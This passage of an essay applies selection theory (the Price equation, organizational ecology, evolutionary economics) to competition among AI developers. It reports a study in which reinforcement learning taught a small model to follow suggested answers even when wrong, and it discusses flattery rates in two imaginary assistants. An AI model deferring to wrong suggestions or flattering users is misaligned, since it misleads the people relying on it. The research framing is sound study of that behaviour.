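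Competition arises when people or programs choose which texts to publish and later models learn from the published ones. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, separates drift from selection mathematically, using simple models that predict each word from the few before it. If nobody filters the output, rare words disappear by chance. A word with frequency p is missing from a batch of M words with probability (1 − p)^M, so a word that makes up one in every 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a batch of 10,000. Riis calls this drift because the word's expected frequency never changes. Publishing only texts that meet a quality standard can preserve patterns that unfiltered copying would erase. In this model, one could find out what selection does by removing the filter.

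### Selection among a model's answers

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) measures the Price equation's selection term in a language model, though not among competing models. It studies reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers to a question and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The population is the set of possible answers, and an answer's fitness is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The transmission term is zero for a trait such as agreeing with the user, because whether a given answer agrees doesn't depend on which version of the model produces it.

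In one experiment, a small Qwen model was trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The model learned to follow nearly all suggestions, including wrong ones, in one of three training runs when 50 percent of the suggestions were right, in two of three at 75 percent, and in two of three at 90 percent. This did not happen with less reliable suggestions. The sum of the selection terms matched the measured change to within 0.016.

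Here "selection" does more than rename the outcome. Deference spread, though nobody rewarded it, because deferential answers were often correct, and changing the reliability of the suggestions changed the result. Soubki and colleagues still present the equation as a way to account for change rather than forecast it. The competition is also between answers inside one model. In a comparison of rival assistants such as Cedar and Maple, the whole change would fall under the transmission term, because one assistant has changed and no user has switched.

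### The missing figures

No published study appears to have estimated both Price terms for any behaviour across a population of AI models. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the equation for AIs that design their successors, but the work is theoretical. Companies hold most of the records needed for such an estimate for closed models, which include the most capable assistants. Outsiders have partial substitutes, such as data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses OpenRouter's monthly figures for the ten most used open models. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because it has few customers and its figures overrepresent models that are hard to get elsewhere.

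A proper estimate for a trait such as flattery would need monthly usage figures for each version of each assistant. It would also need a flattery score for every version from a test that stays the same, since a harder test could make an assistant seem to have got worse. Researchers would have to test each version while it was on sale, because outsiders cannot use a closed model after its company withdraws it. They would need to know which version replaced which, and whether users chose the new one or the company moved them. To rule out causes such as default contracts, companies would have to assign customers at random to more and less flattering versions.

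Open models are more practical to start with, because old versions usually remain available for testing. Longpre and colleagues have released the models' download histories, and Laufer and colleagues have released their family trees. A research team could test the language models among the 2,875 leaders and compare each one's behaviour with its parent's and with its later downloads. Studying licences would require no testing, because the public family trees already contain each model's licence and its number of recorded derivatives, which is enough to calculate both terms.

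## Structural inertia in organizations and AI developers

The download histories and family trees of AI models could show how much selection has changed the models so far. How much it can change them in future depends partly on how fast companies adapt, because selection works only if differences between companies last long enough to affect which ones grow and which fail.

Suppose 100 software firms compete for the same customers. Sixty sell their programs outright and forty rent them by subscription, and customers come to prefer subscriptions. If firms can switch overnight, all sixty do, and the share offering subscriptions goes from 40 to 100 percent without any firm opening or closing. Some may still go bankrupt later, but not because they charge differently from the others. Now suppose no firm can switch, and half of the sixty close. That leaves 30 firms selling outright and 40 offering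 subscriptions, so the subscription share rises to about 57 percent. In the Price equation, the first change is all transmission and the second is all selection.

### Adaptation or replacement

In 1977 the sociologists Hannan and Freeman asked, in *The Population Ecology of Organizations*, why there are so many kinds of organization. They thought that organizations resist change strongly enough to need a model based on competition and selection in whole populations. Most of their colleagues would have said instead that managers study their surroundings and adjust their organizations to fit. Dollimore (2013), in *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz's Critique*, quotes Hannan and Freeman's remark that there is "no reason to presume" that the variety reflects "only or even primarily adaptation". In a 1989 book they argued that the main features of organizations change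 mostly because new organizations replace old ones, rather than because existing ones adapt. This contrast between adaptation and replacement is Lewontin's distinction between transformational and variational change, applied to firms, unions and newspapers.

Hannan and Freeman gave ordinary reasons why organizations resist change. A company has already paid for its buildings and trained its staff. Its managers see only part of what is going on, and departments that would lose from a reorganization fight it. Licences and regulations make it hard to enter a new field, and customers may distrust a firm that abandons what it was known for. Hannan and Freeman also adopted the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's idea that organizations keep the features that were common when they were founded. If so, the present make-up of a population of organizations would reflect the conditions in which they were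 founded more than anything their managers have done since.

### The 1984 argument

Hannan and Freeman assumed inertia in 1977. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), they tried to explain where it comes from and concluded that selection produces it.

In Hannan and Freeman's account, customers, investors and courts want organizations to be reliable and accountable. A reliable organization produces results of consistent quality, and an accountable one can document how it used its resources and reached its decisions. Hannan and Freeman assume that selection in modern societies favours organizations with both qualities. To be reliable and accountable, an organization has to do much the same thing today as it did yesterday, so its structure must be reproducible. But whatever makes a structure easy to reproduce also makes it hard to change. It follows that selection favours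 organizations with high inertia.

For example, doctors need a hospital laboratory's blood tests to give consistent results regardless of the day or who is on duty, and they need a record of who did what. The laboratory therefore writes down its procedures, trains staff to follow them and checks that they do. To adopt a better test, it has to rewrite the procedures, retrain staff and check their work again. A careless laboratory could switch in an afternoon, but doctors would stop using it because its results and records are unreliable.

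This reverses the common view that competition rewards adaptable organizations. But the argument depends on its first assumption, which fits a hospital laboratory better than a fashion label, whose customers want something new each season.

Hannan and Freeman define inertia relative to how fast an organization's environment changes, a qualification that matters for AI. A newspaper that needs three years to reorganize is flexible enough if its readers' tastes shift every twenty years. If they shift every year, they will have shifted again before the newspaper finishes reorganizing, and it might have done better to stay as it was. This definition is sensible, but it makes counterexamples easy to explain away. A researcher who finds a firm that changed in time can always say that its environment must have been slow. To prevent this, someone has to measure how fast the firms and their environments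 change before seeing which firms survived.

The other qualification is that the claim mainly concerns an organization's core, which Hannan and Freeman define as its stated goals, forms of authority, core technology and marketing strategy. Peripheral features, such as the number of departments or levels of management, are easier and less dangerous to change. Hannan and Freeman expected attempts to change the core to raise the risk of death. During a reorganization, old procedures no longer work and new ones don't work yet, so the organization is about as unreliable as a new one. New organizations die at high rates, which Stinchcombe called the liability of newness.

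Twenty years later, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, turned part of this into a theorem. Under their assumptions, the median level of inertia in a closed population rises over time, and selection for inertia is stronger when an organization's design is more intricate and when its structure is more opaque. In an intricate company, a change in one department forces changes in others, and managers who cannot see these connections beforehand begin reorganizations that take far longer than they planned. A closed population gains no members from outside, so the median can rise simply because flexible organizations die off. As with the AI systems that managers found too troublesome to remove, this would not by itself produce an organization more inert than any in the original population.

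### Newspapers, savings banks and start-ups

The prediction about core change is the easiest part of the theory to test, because historical records often show when an organization changed and when it closed. *Resetting the Clock* (Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett, 1993) follows 1,011 Finnish newspapers from 1771 to 1963. It estimates how major changes, such as in what a paper covered or how often it came out, affected the paper's hazard of failure, the rate at which papers still in business closed.

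The hazard rose immediately after a change and then fell over time. It rose more for older papers, as expected if change destroys reliability that an organization has spent years building. A paper that had changed once was also more likely to make the same kind of change again, especially soon afterwards. Hannan and Freeman's theory does not predict this repetition. The repetition suggests that organizations can get into the habit of changing, so a history of frequent change may itself be a lasting difference between them.

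The results fit the theory, but they also fit a simpler explanation. A newspaper that is losing readers is more likely to relaunch and more likely to close. Closures would then cluster after relaunches even if relaunching did no harm, and the risk of closing would later fall for the newspapers that survived the bad period. Nobody could assign Finnish newspapers to relaunch at random, so this explanation is hard to rule out completely.

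Barnett and Carroll (1995), in *Modeling Internal Organizational Change*, reviewed studies of this kind and found mixed evidence. To help explain why, they distinguished the content of a change, which is the difference between the old arrangement and the new one, from its process, which is the disruption of getting from one to the other. A newspaper that moves from weekly to daily publication may end up with a better product and still fail because of the confusion during the move. Hannan and Freeman's prediction is about process. A study that records only that a change occurred, and not whether the new arrangement suited the market, mixes the two effects, so the benefits of the new arrangement can hide the harm from the disruption.

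Core change is sometimes less dangerous than staying the same, and it may help most when the environment has just changed a great deal. Haveman (1992), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, studied savings and loan associations in California, which had mainly made home loans until deregulation and changes in interest rates disrupted their business. Moving into new markets could improve their performance and chances of survival, particularly when the new business was close to what they already knew.

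The most relevant evidence for AI companies comes from young technology firms. *Organizational Blueprints for Success in High-Tech Start-Ups* (Baron and Hannan, 2002) reports on a study of nearly 200 firms in Silicon Valley. The researchers asked founders how they had meant to recruit, motivate and supervise people. Some wanted to hire stars and leave them alone, for example, while others wanted the firm to be something like a family. Firms that later abandoned the founders' model were more likely to fail than those that kept it, and they lost more of their staff, especially their longest-serving employees. Changing how they managed people was risky even though these firms worked in fast-moving markets and changed their products constantly.

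Together, the studies support a moderate version of the theory. Some core changes endanger an organization for some time afterward, and the danger depends on what the organization changes and how much its environment has changed. This is enough for selection among organizations to matter, but it doesn't show that replacement usually matters more than adaptation. Showing that would require measuring how much of the total change in a population comes from each.

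### Is it Darwinian?

Even if change comes mainly from firms being founded and failing, it may not be Darwinian. In *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology*, Reydon and Scholz (2014) restate an argument they first made in 2009, that the field that grew out of Hannan and Freeman's work is not Darwinian, although its founders considered it so. They argue in part, as they also did against generalized Darwinism, that if shared features define a population, a firm that becomes something really new has left it.

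The rest of the argument is about reproduction. Fast antelopes have fast young, which stay in the herd and breed with it. A successful newspaper has no young, and the organizations that imitate its methods may be magazines or radio stations. Reydon and Scholz write that organizations "do not 'breed true'", and in fact they do not breed at all. Selection can remove some kinds of newspaper from the population. But without offspring that resemble successful parents, small improvements cannot accumulate into new kinds, and an explanation of diversity needs that accumulation.

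Dollimore agrees that organizational ecologists defined populations badly, but considers their theory incomplete rather than un-Darwinian because it lacks an account of inheritance. Hannan and Freeman said they had not tried to provide one. Dollimore would fill the gap with routines, a firm's regular ways of doing things, which spread as the firms that use them prosper. Adaptation and selection would then no longer be rival explanations, because a firm that learns something creates a new variant on which selection can act.

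Reydon and Scholz accept that routines get copied, but they object that nothing directs a successful firm's routines towards other firms of the same kind. This is a good objection to imitation in general, but it has less force against companies started by former employees, who often build the same kind of product with methods they learned at the old firm. Anthropic, whose founders had worked at OpenAI, is an example. Such companies are the closest thing the AI industry has to offspring, but there are only a handful of them, so they provide limited support for a theory of descent.

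The dispute matters for forecasts about AI because survival and failure alone cannot produce developers worse than any that exist now. That requires new companies to inherit something from the survivors, with variation.

### New models from the same developers

A released AI model is inert, because its weights stay the same until somebody changes them, but its developer replaces it within months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows that by the start of September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had beaten the score Fable 5 had reached by early June, and that Fable 5.2 was in the lead by 3 December. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists three versions of the Chinese model GLM released in the same year, in February, June and August.

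AI developers can have structural inertia even if they release new models often. A newspaper prints a new issue every day without changing its structure, and it needs a stable structure to get the paper out on time. A new model may be more like a new issue than like a reorganization, since the developer can use the same data suppliers, the same kind of training and the same sales staff for each version.

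How quickly rivals catch up is a better guide to how long an advantage lasts. For each major open-weight model, Raschka found the date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi's had been only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. At their release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95.

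Other measurements mostly give somewhat longer lags:

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

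Barry's figure, published by the research group Epoch AI, is for GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months in the same field for two slightly earlier models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag also varies with the type of test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Followers may therefore match leaders' scores on public benchmarks sooner than they match the underlying ability.

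None of these figures measures copying directly. A company can catch up by training on a rival's outputs, by reading the same research papers or by having the same idea a little later. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have had models this good in private before releasing them, and some hold back finished models for safety reasons. The lag also concerns only ability, so a rival may match Claude's programming in three months without ever trying to match its manners.

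Still, the lags suggest that selection may have little time to act on any single improvement. Suppose two assistants have equal use until one gains a feature that makes its use grow 5 percent a month faster than the other's. If the rival copies the feature after three months, the first assistant will have reached about 54 percent of their combined use. If copying takes seven months, it will have reached 58 percent. If the rival never copies the feature, the first assistant will reach 95 percent after five years. With fast copying, the feature spreads mostly because the rival changes its product, and that part of the spread belongs to the transmission term.

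That calculation treats each improvement separately, and Raschka's figures also support the opposite conclusion. Several leading open models came out roughly two to six months after the closed models whose scores they matched, yet on 3 December a closed model still led, with Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 337. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a gap that "resets every release cycle". A developer that is always three months late changes much faster than a Finnish newspaper, but its environment consists largely of competitors that change just as fast, so it may still be too slow by Hannan and Freeman's relative definition. The ability to be first persists in such a market, and it could decide which companies grow even though no particular feature stays exclusive for long.

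Selection can therefore operate even when companies change, as long as the differences between them last. Cedar and Maple, the two imaginary assistants that flattered in 20 and 40 percent of their answers, both halved their rates in a year, so Maple still flattered twice as often as Cedar. If Maple's use again grew by half while Cedar's stayed level, selection would raise average flattery by another 0.9 percentage points, compared with 2 points the year before. If the updates had instead brought both to 15 percent, selection could not have changed the average, however many users switched between them.

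### What may be slow to change at an AI company

Differences between AI companies are more likely to last than differences between their models, and the business model may be one example. A company that depends on selling access to its model cannot easily publish the weights, because customers could then run the model without paying it. Alibaba and Amazon also rent out computers, so they can give a model away and still earn money when people run it on those computers. A company that funds its assistant through advertising has a reason to keep people talking to it, and that reason stays the same with every new version of the model.

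But business models can also change. Mozilla notes that a major American laboratory resumed releasing open weights in the six weeks after Mozilla's first draft. However, publishing one model is a smaller change than giving up the income from the others, so a change of policy on weights may be peripheral at one company and core at another.

A developer's legal form changes more slowly than its models. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, added a for-profit arm with capped returns in 2019, and turned that arm into a public benefit corporation in 2025, after long discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It released many generations of models in those ten years. This history also shows that a developer can change its core and grow enormously, which counts against a simple reading of the 1984 theory, although one successful company is little evidence about the average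 risk of such changes.

Dependence on investors may be the hardest of these to escape. At first, a start-up that trains large models needs more money than its customers provide, and each funding round adds investors who expect a return. Google, by contrast, can pay for its models with advertising revenue. This difference has lasted through many releases and could affect how long a company can afford to offer a safer but unpopular product.

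Researchers could test whether any of this reaches the models' behaviour by giving every version that ten developers release over three years the same test for flattery. If the same companies' models consistently flattered most across updates, and if those companies earned their money in similar ways, there would be a lasting trait for market selection to act on. If the ranking changed with every release, the growth and failure of companies could not explain much about flattery. A company that started showing advertisements halfway through would be especially informative, because its later models should flatter more than its earlier ones if the business model matters.

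## Routines and the evolutionary theory of the firm

A firm's routines, such as how it sets prices or tests goods before sale, can outlast many products, just as an AI company's way of earning money can outlast many models. If routines differ between firms and affect profits, markets could select among the routines. Economists came to this idea through an older dispute about whether a market needs managers who know what they are doing.

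### Survival without foresight

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that profit maximization, which textbooks assume of firms, cannot guide action when the future is uncertain. Every choice has a range of possible outcomes, and a manager cannot know which choice will earn the most. But a firm can survive on a positive profit, even if it isn't the highest possible. It earns that profit by doing better than its actual competitors, which it can do even if every firm, including itself, performs poorly.

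In Alchian's example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving after the rest have run out of fuel. If the stations move to another road, the surviving traffic will be on that road instead, even though no traveller has changed course. The prediction is not circular, because the economist knew where the petrol was before seeing who got through.

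The same reasoning applies to real firms. Suppose wages rise, and every employer tells a researcher that they kept the same number of workers. Firms that already used little labour per machine now have a cost advantage, so more of them survive, and the industry's overall use of labour per machine falls. Because this change is entirely variational, a survey of managers would not detect it.

Alchian also warned against mistaking luck for skill. Suppose two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing. So the fact that a firm has lasted a hundred years is weak evidence of good management unless we know how many firms started when it did.

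Alchian then added the purposes that real managers have. Firms copy what successful firms seem to have in common, and a firm that copies badly may stumble on something better. Imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. Alchian did not expect this process to find the best way of running a firm. He compared trial and error to a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down again to reach the top of the mound.

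### Friedman's stronger claim

Friedman (1953) expected selection to leave only firms that act as if they were maximizing profit, because firms that strayed far from maximization would fail. He allowed that the immediate cause of a firm's behaviour might be "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot" (quoted in *Special Issue Introduction*, a review of evolutionary thinking about organizations). He compared the surviving firms to expert pool players, who make shots as if they had done complicated calculations. *A Tale of Two Classics* attributes the players' skill to countless hours of practice instead. Friedman held that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions, so a survey showing that managers never do the calculations would not have troubled him.

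*One analogy can hide another* (2009) notes that both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximization admire Alchian's article. But Alchian's claim is weaker than Friedman's. Suppose a town's three restaurants earn 2, 5 and 8 percent on their capital, and a perfectly run restaurant, which nobody has opened, would earn 15. Alchian's argument implies that the 8-percent restaurant will probably outgrow the others. Friedman's argument requires the survivors to resemble the 15-percent restaurant.

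Schwesinger (2013), in *Natural and Economic Selection*, draws a similar lesson from biology. Natural selection can act only on the variants that an animal's existing gene networks make possible, and no fundamentally new body plan has appeared since the Cambrian, about half a billion years ago. An economist who expects the best behaviour to win should also explain how a firm would come to try it.

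The economist Sidney Winter examined Friedman's claim in his 1964 doctoral dissertation. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that he built simple models of an evolving industry and found that Friedman's conclusion depended on assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, describes this work as an attempt to identify the circumstances in which selection would favour maximizers.

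One requirement is stable inheritance of whatever made a firm succeed. Suppose 1,000 shops set their prices each year by rolling dice. Some will hit on the most profitable price, earn well and open more branches. But the next year they all roll again, and the new branches' prices are no better on average than anyone else's, so the profitable price does not spread. "Random chance", which is on Friedman's list, therefore cannot support his conclusion unless firms keep the behavior they arrived at by chance.

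Profits must also lead to growth. A family that owns the best restaurant in town but doesn't want to open a second will not displace the others. And the market must stay much the same while the best firms take over, or the behaviour that made them grow may no longer be the best. Winter thinks a good theory of the firm would show when economists can reasonably assume that firms maximize profits.

### Penrose's objection

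The economist Edith Penrose rejected the comparison with biology in 1952. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, explains that she accepted analogies as illustrations, but as explanations only if the two processes have enough in common for the explanation of one to explain at least part of the other. Penrose thought that firms and organisms fail this test because people run firms with goals in mind. Businesses grow because their owners seek profits, and calling the owners' innovations chance mutations leaves those innovations unexplained.

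This objection matters little for the wage example, where the industry changes regardless of what employers intend. It is more serious when we ask where new routines come from, or why firms copy one routine and ignore another. A theory of selection has to explain both, and the explanations will usually involve what people wanted.

Penrose also worried that biological language makes the growth of large firms seem natural and inevitable, and so distracts people from questions of ethics and public policy. She cited John D. Rockefeller, who had called the growth of a large business "merely a survival of the fittest". The same worry applies to AI, since people who regard competition among AI companies as a fact of nature may not ask which laws and contracts shape it. Penrose later became friendlier to evolutionary economics and praised its growth in 1995.

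### The 1982 model, step by step

Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, gave firms purposes without making them maximizers. They drew on research at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, whose scholars had observed large companies directly. Prices and output there came from standard procedures and local negotiation, and managers did not work out the best choice afresh each time. Fontanelli (2023), in *Theories of market selection*, describes two of the book's models. In simplified form, they work like this:

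1. Each firm starts with some capital, such as machines, and a technique for using it.
2. Every firm produces as much as its capital and technique allow, and total output determines the price.
3. Each firm calculates its profit.
4. A firm with unsatisfactory profits looks for a better technique, either by trying something new or by copying another firm. If what it finds is worse, it keeps the old one.
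5. Firms spend their profits on more capital, while firms with losses shrink. A firm with no capital left closes.
6. The next period begins with the new amounts of capital and the new techniques.

The second model changes the fourth step. Firms spend part of their profits on research, and spending more raises their chance of finding or copying a technique. Some firms innovate, while others only imitate.

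Suppose two bakeries have 100 ovens each. An oven costs $10,000 a year to run, and bread sells for $1 a loaf. The first bakery has a better baking schedule and gets 12,000 loaves a year from each oven, while the second gets 8,000. The first makes a profit of $200,000 and the second loses as much. If a used oven costs $20,000, the second bakery has to sell ten ovens to cover its loss, and the first can buy them with its profit. The first would then own 55 percent of the ovens, and average output would rise from 10,000 loaves per oven to 10,200.

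That rise is due to selection, since neither bakery has changed its methods. The second bakery then responds to its losses by copying the first one's schedule, and the average rises to 12,000. This second rise is nine times as large as the first, and it belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation because a bakery has changed its schedule.

The fifth step of the model is therefore Darwinian in Lewontin's sense, but the fourth is harder to classify. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) read the book as applying variation, replication and selection to firms, with routines as the replicators. If the unit is the schedule rather than the bakery, the good schedule has gained a user and the bad one has lost its last, so the second rise also counts as selection. Even then, the search differs from mutation in animals, because firms start searching when they are doing badly, and they reject a change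 before using it if it looks worse.

### Market shares and the replicator equation

Many later models replace the fifth step with the replicator equation, which comes from population biology. Nelson and Winter's two models do not use it. Fontanelli gives a version for market shares, which one can write as:

s′ = s × [1 + χ(a − ā)/ā]

Here s is a firm's share of the market in one period and s′ is its share in the next. Its fitness, a, is often its productivity, and ā is the average productivity of all firms, with larger firms counting for more. χ (chi) measures how strongly differences in productivity affect market share. It is low if, for example, customers find it hard to switch suppliers. Firms above the average gain share, and firms below it lose the same total amount.

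In the bakery example, s is a bakery's share of the ovens, productivity is in thousands of loaves per oven, and χ is 0.5. In the first year, the better bakery's share goes from 0.5 to 0.5 × [1 + 0.5 × (12 − 10)/10] = 0.55, as before. In the second year the average productivity is 10.2, so the share rises to about 0.60, and after ten years it is about 0.87. If neither bakery ever changes its schedule, the better one approaches a monopoly. If the other bakery copies the better one's schedule after the first year, both have average productivity and the shares stay at 0.55 and 0.45.

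The equation also implies that selection works faster when firms differ more. In one period, selection raises average productivity by χ times the variance of productivity, divided by the average. For the bakeries, this is 0.5 × 4/10 = 0.2 thousand, or 200 loaves per oven. If they had started with 11,000 and 9,000 loaves per oven, the variance would have been a quarter as large and the rise 50 loaves.

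### Patterns that several theories can produce

Nelson and Winter built their first model to explain the changes in output, capital, labour and wages in the American economy that Robert Solow had analysed in 1957. None of the firms in the model maximizes anything. Since theories based on maximization and theories based on routines can both account for economic growth, growth is not evidence for either. Winter likewise criticizes mainstream economists for counting successful predictions in their own favour even when an evolutionary theory would have predicted the same thing.

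In the second model, a few firms can come to dominate an industry, more so when firms invest their profits aggressively. Later models reproduce more of what economists observe. Fontanelli credits one that Giovanni Dosi and colleagues published in 2017 with matching the large and lasting productivity gaps between firms, the mix of many small firms and a few huge ones, and the steadier growth of large firms.

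Much simpler theories can produce some of these patterns. In a model that Herbert Simon and Charles Bonini published in 1958, firms grow by a process like drawing balls from an urn. Suppose the urn holds ten balls, each a different colour and each representing a firm. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. That firm now has two of the eleven balls, so it is twice as likely as any other to be drawn next. If this continues, and a new colour is added now and then, a few firms become enormous while most stay small, even though no firm is better than another at anything.

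A third kind of theory assumes rational firms. In Boyan Jovanovic's 1982 model, firms gradually learn how productive they are, and those that find they are too unproductive leave the market. The survivors are more productive, and small firms grow less steadily than large ones. So an economist cannot tell from the sizes and growth rates of firms alone whether routines, luck or rational calculation produced them.

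The theories differ more over what causes concentration. In the standard models of rational firms, higher fixed costs make a market more concentrated by weakening competition. In evolutionary models, a market becomes more concentrated when competition gets tougher, because the leading firms gain share faster. An economist could test this by checking whether the largest firms gained or lost market share after a new rule made it easier to switch suppliers. Direct tests of whether fitter firms grow faster have so far given the replicator equation little support, according to Fontanelli.

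### Finding a routine before seeing its results

Routines could plausibly explain lasting performance gaps between firms, because rivals may find it hard to copy what a firm does every day. But to test this, researchers have to identify the routines without looking at which firms did well. Company manuals are a poor guide to these routines. Winter distinguishes a "nominal routine", the procedure that people are supposed to follow, from the behaviour they actually repeat. A hospital's manual may require a second nurse to check every dose, but on a busy ward the second nurse may instead sign all the forms at the end of the shift.

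Laboratory experiments test for routines more directly. In 1994 Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan had pairs of people practise a cooperative game. The pairs became faster, but their speed depended on how the problem was presented as well as on its logic. Perfectly rational players would make the same choices in any two versions with the same logic. Winter regards this as compelling evidence that groups store routines in the same kind of memory that individuals use for skills. The pairs' speed might not have depended on presentation, so the result is more informative than another model that reproduces the sizes of firms. But a pair of players is very different from a company, and speed is itself a measure of performance.

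Research on whole companies has had more trouble separating routines from results. In 1997 David Teece, Gary Pisano and Amy Shuen defined a "dynamic capability" as a firm's ability to combine and rearrange its skills to cope with rapid change. Winter found more than 22,000 citations of their paper, but he notes that the definition describes what such a capability does but not what it is. If the only evidence that a firm has the capability is that it adapted, then explaining the adaptation by the capability is circular, like saying that the fittest spread because they were fit.

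Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss complained in 2005 that researchers were using routines to explain companies without explaining how individuals produce those routines. Winter answers that individual habits and skills can provide the foundation for routines, but accepts that nobody has fully worked out how they combine into something a large organization can do.

Winter's assessment is mixed. The 1982 book has had more influence on research in management, technology and organizations than on economics. He also finds two parts of the evolutionary tradition "weakly joined". Some researchers model how firms solve problems and learn, while others model markets and largely invent the firms' routines, with some attention to plausibility. The market models therefore show what would happen if firms had certain routines, but not whether real firms have them.

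### What a model of AI developers would need

In the bakery example, the firm is the interactor and the baking schedule is the replicator. In AI development, the interactor could be the company, and the replicator could be a practice such as training each new assistant on users' ratings of the previous one's answers. This practice is a good candidate because a company can repeat it with every model, and it may encourage assistants to flatter users. A researcher would have to read the training code or ask the engineers to find out whether the company really follows the practice, since a published policy is only a nominal routine.

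An evolutionary model would also have to specify how the practice is copied. Within a company, code and experienced staff can carry it from one project to the next. Another company can learn it from a research paper or by hiring those staff. But a rival that trains its own AI model on the assistant's answers may reproduce the flattery without adopting the practice.

The link between profit and growth needs the most revision. In Nelson and Winter's model, firms pay for growth out of profits, but an AI start-up can lose money for years and still grow if investors keep funding it. A practice that attracts users may therefore spread because it impresses investors, even if it never earns back its cost. Anyone applying the model to AI would need to specify how much revenue and investment each contribute to the computing power for the next system.

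It would also need a rule for what companies do when they fall behind, because a practice that rivals can't copy spreads only as fast as the leader grows.

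## How strongly markets select among firms

A practice that rivals cannot copy spreads only as fast as the firms that use it grow, so its spread depends on how strongly markets favour better firms. In most of the company data that economists have studied, which come from several countries, productive firms outgrow their rivals by much less than theories of market selection predict. There is stronger evidence that selection affects which firms close. In American retailing during the 1990s, nearly all productivity growth came from new shops replacing old ones.

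### Two ways to measure selection

Most of these studies measure productivity as value added per worker, which is a firm's sales minus the cost of materials and other bought-in inputs, divided by its number of employees. An industry's average productivity can rise because firms improve, because better firms take a larger share of the industry, or because better new firms replace worse old ones. A productivity decomposition splits the rise into these parts. Suppose an industry consists of a few furniture workshops:

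| Workshop | Share of workers before | Share of workers after | Chairs per worker before | Chairs per worker after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 50% | 60% | 10 | 11 |
| South | 30% | 20% | 6 | 6 |
| East (closes) | 20% | – | 4 | – |
| West (opens) | – | 20% | – | 9 |

Average output rises from 7.6 to 9.6 chairs per worker. North's output per worker rises by one chair, which contributes 0.55 when multiplied by North's average share of the workers, 55 percent. A tenth of the industry's workers move from South, which averages 6 chairs per worker over the two periods, to North, which averages 10.5, and this contributes 0.45. Replacing East with West contributes 0.2 × (9 − 4), or 1.0.

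Change within firms corresponds to the transmission term of the Price equation, and shifts between firms correspond to the selection term. West is harder to assign to either term because it has no ancestor in the earlier population. The decomposition also does not identify the causes of these changes. North may have grown because its chairs were cheaper, or because South's owner fell ill.

The other method compares individual firms. Researchers use a regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with others, to predict each firm's growth or survival from its productivity or profit. A typical equation for growth is:

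g = a + b + β₀π + β₁π₋₁ + u + ε

Here g is the growth of a firm's sales over the year, π is the logarithm of its productivity this year, and π₋₁ is the same for last year. The constant a is the same for every firm, and b is the effect of anything that affected all firms that year. The term u stands for the firm's lasting, unmeasured features, and ε for everything else. The coefficients β₀ and β₁ describe how growth changes with productivity.

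Researchers also report explained variance, the share of the variation in growth that productivity accounts for. It ranges from 0, where productivity does not help predict growth, to 100 percent, where it predicts growth perfectly. Even at 16 percent, knowing every firm's productivity would reduce a forecaster's errors by only about 8 percent.

### Manufacturers in Europe and the United States

*Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence* (Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, 2010) examined Italian manufacturers from 1991 to 2004 and French ones from 1989 to 2004, all with at least 20 employees. Productivity varied widely among firms, so selection had large differences to act on. In 2004, firms near the top of an Italian industry produced 3.3 to 8.6 times as much per worker as firms near the bottom, depending on the industry, and such gaps lasted for years.

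When Bottazzi and colleagues plotted growth against productivity, the best-fitting line was nearly flat. By their formula, productivity explained an average of 12 percent of the variance in growth in Italy and 13 percent in France. They report a lower figure in their text, usually under 5 percent, apparently because they treat the formula's result as a share of the explained variance rather than of the total variance.

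More productive firms earned higher profit margins. Productivity accounted for about 35 percent of the variance in margins in Italy and 42 percent in France. But margins accounted for only about 10 percent of the variance in growth in Italy and 7 percent in France. This fits poorly with models like Nelson and Winter's, in which firms spend their profits on expansion, because many profitable firms evidently use the money for something else.

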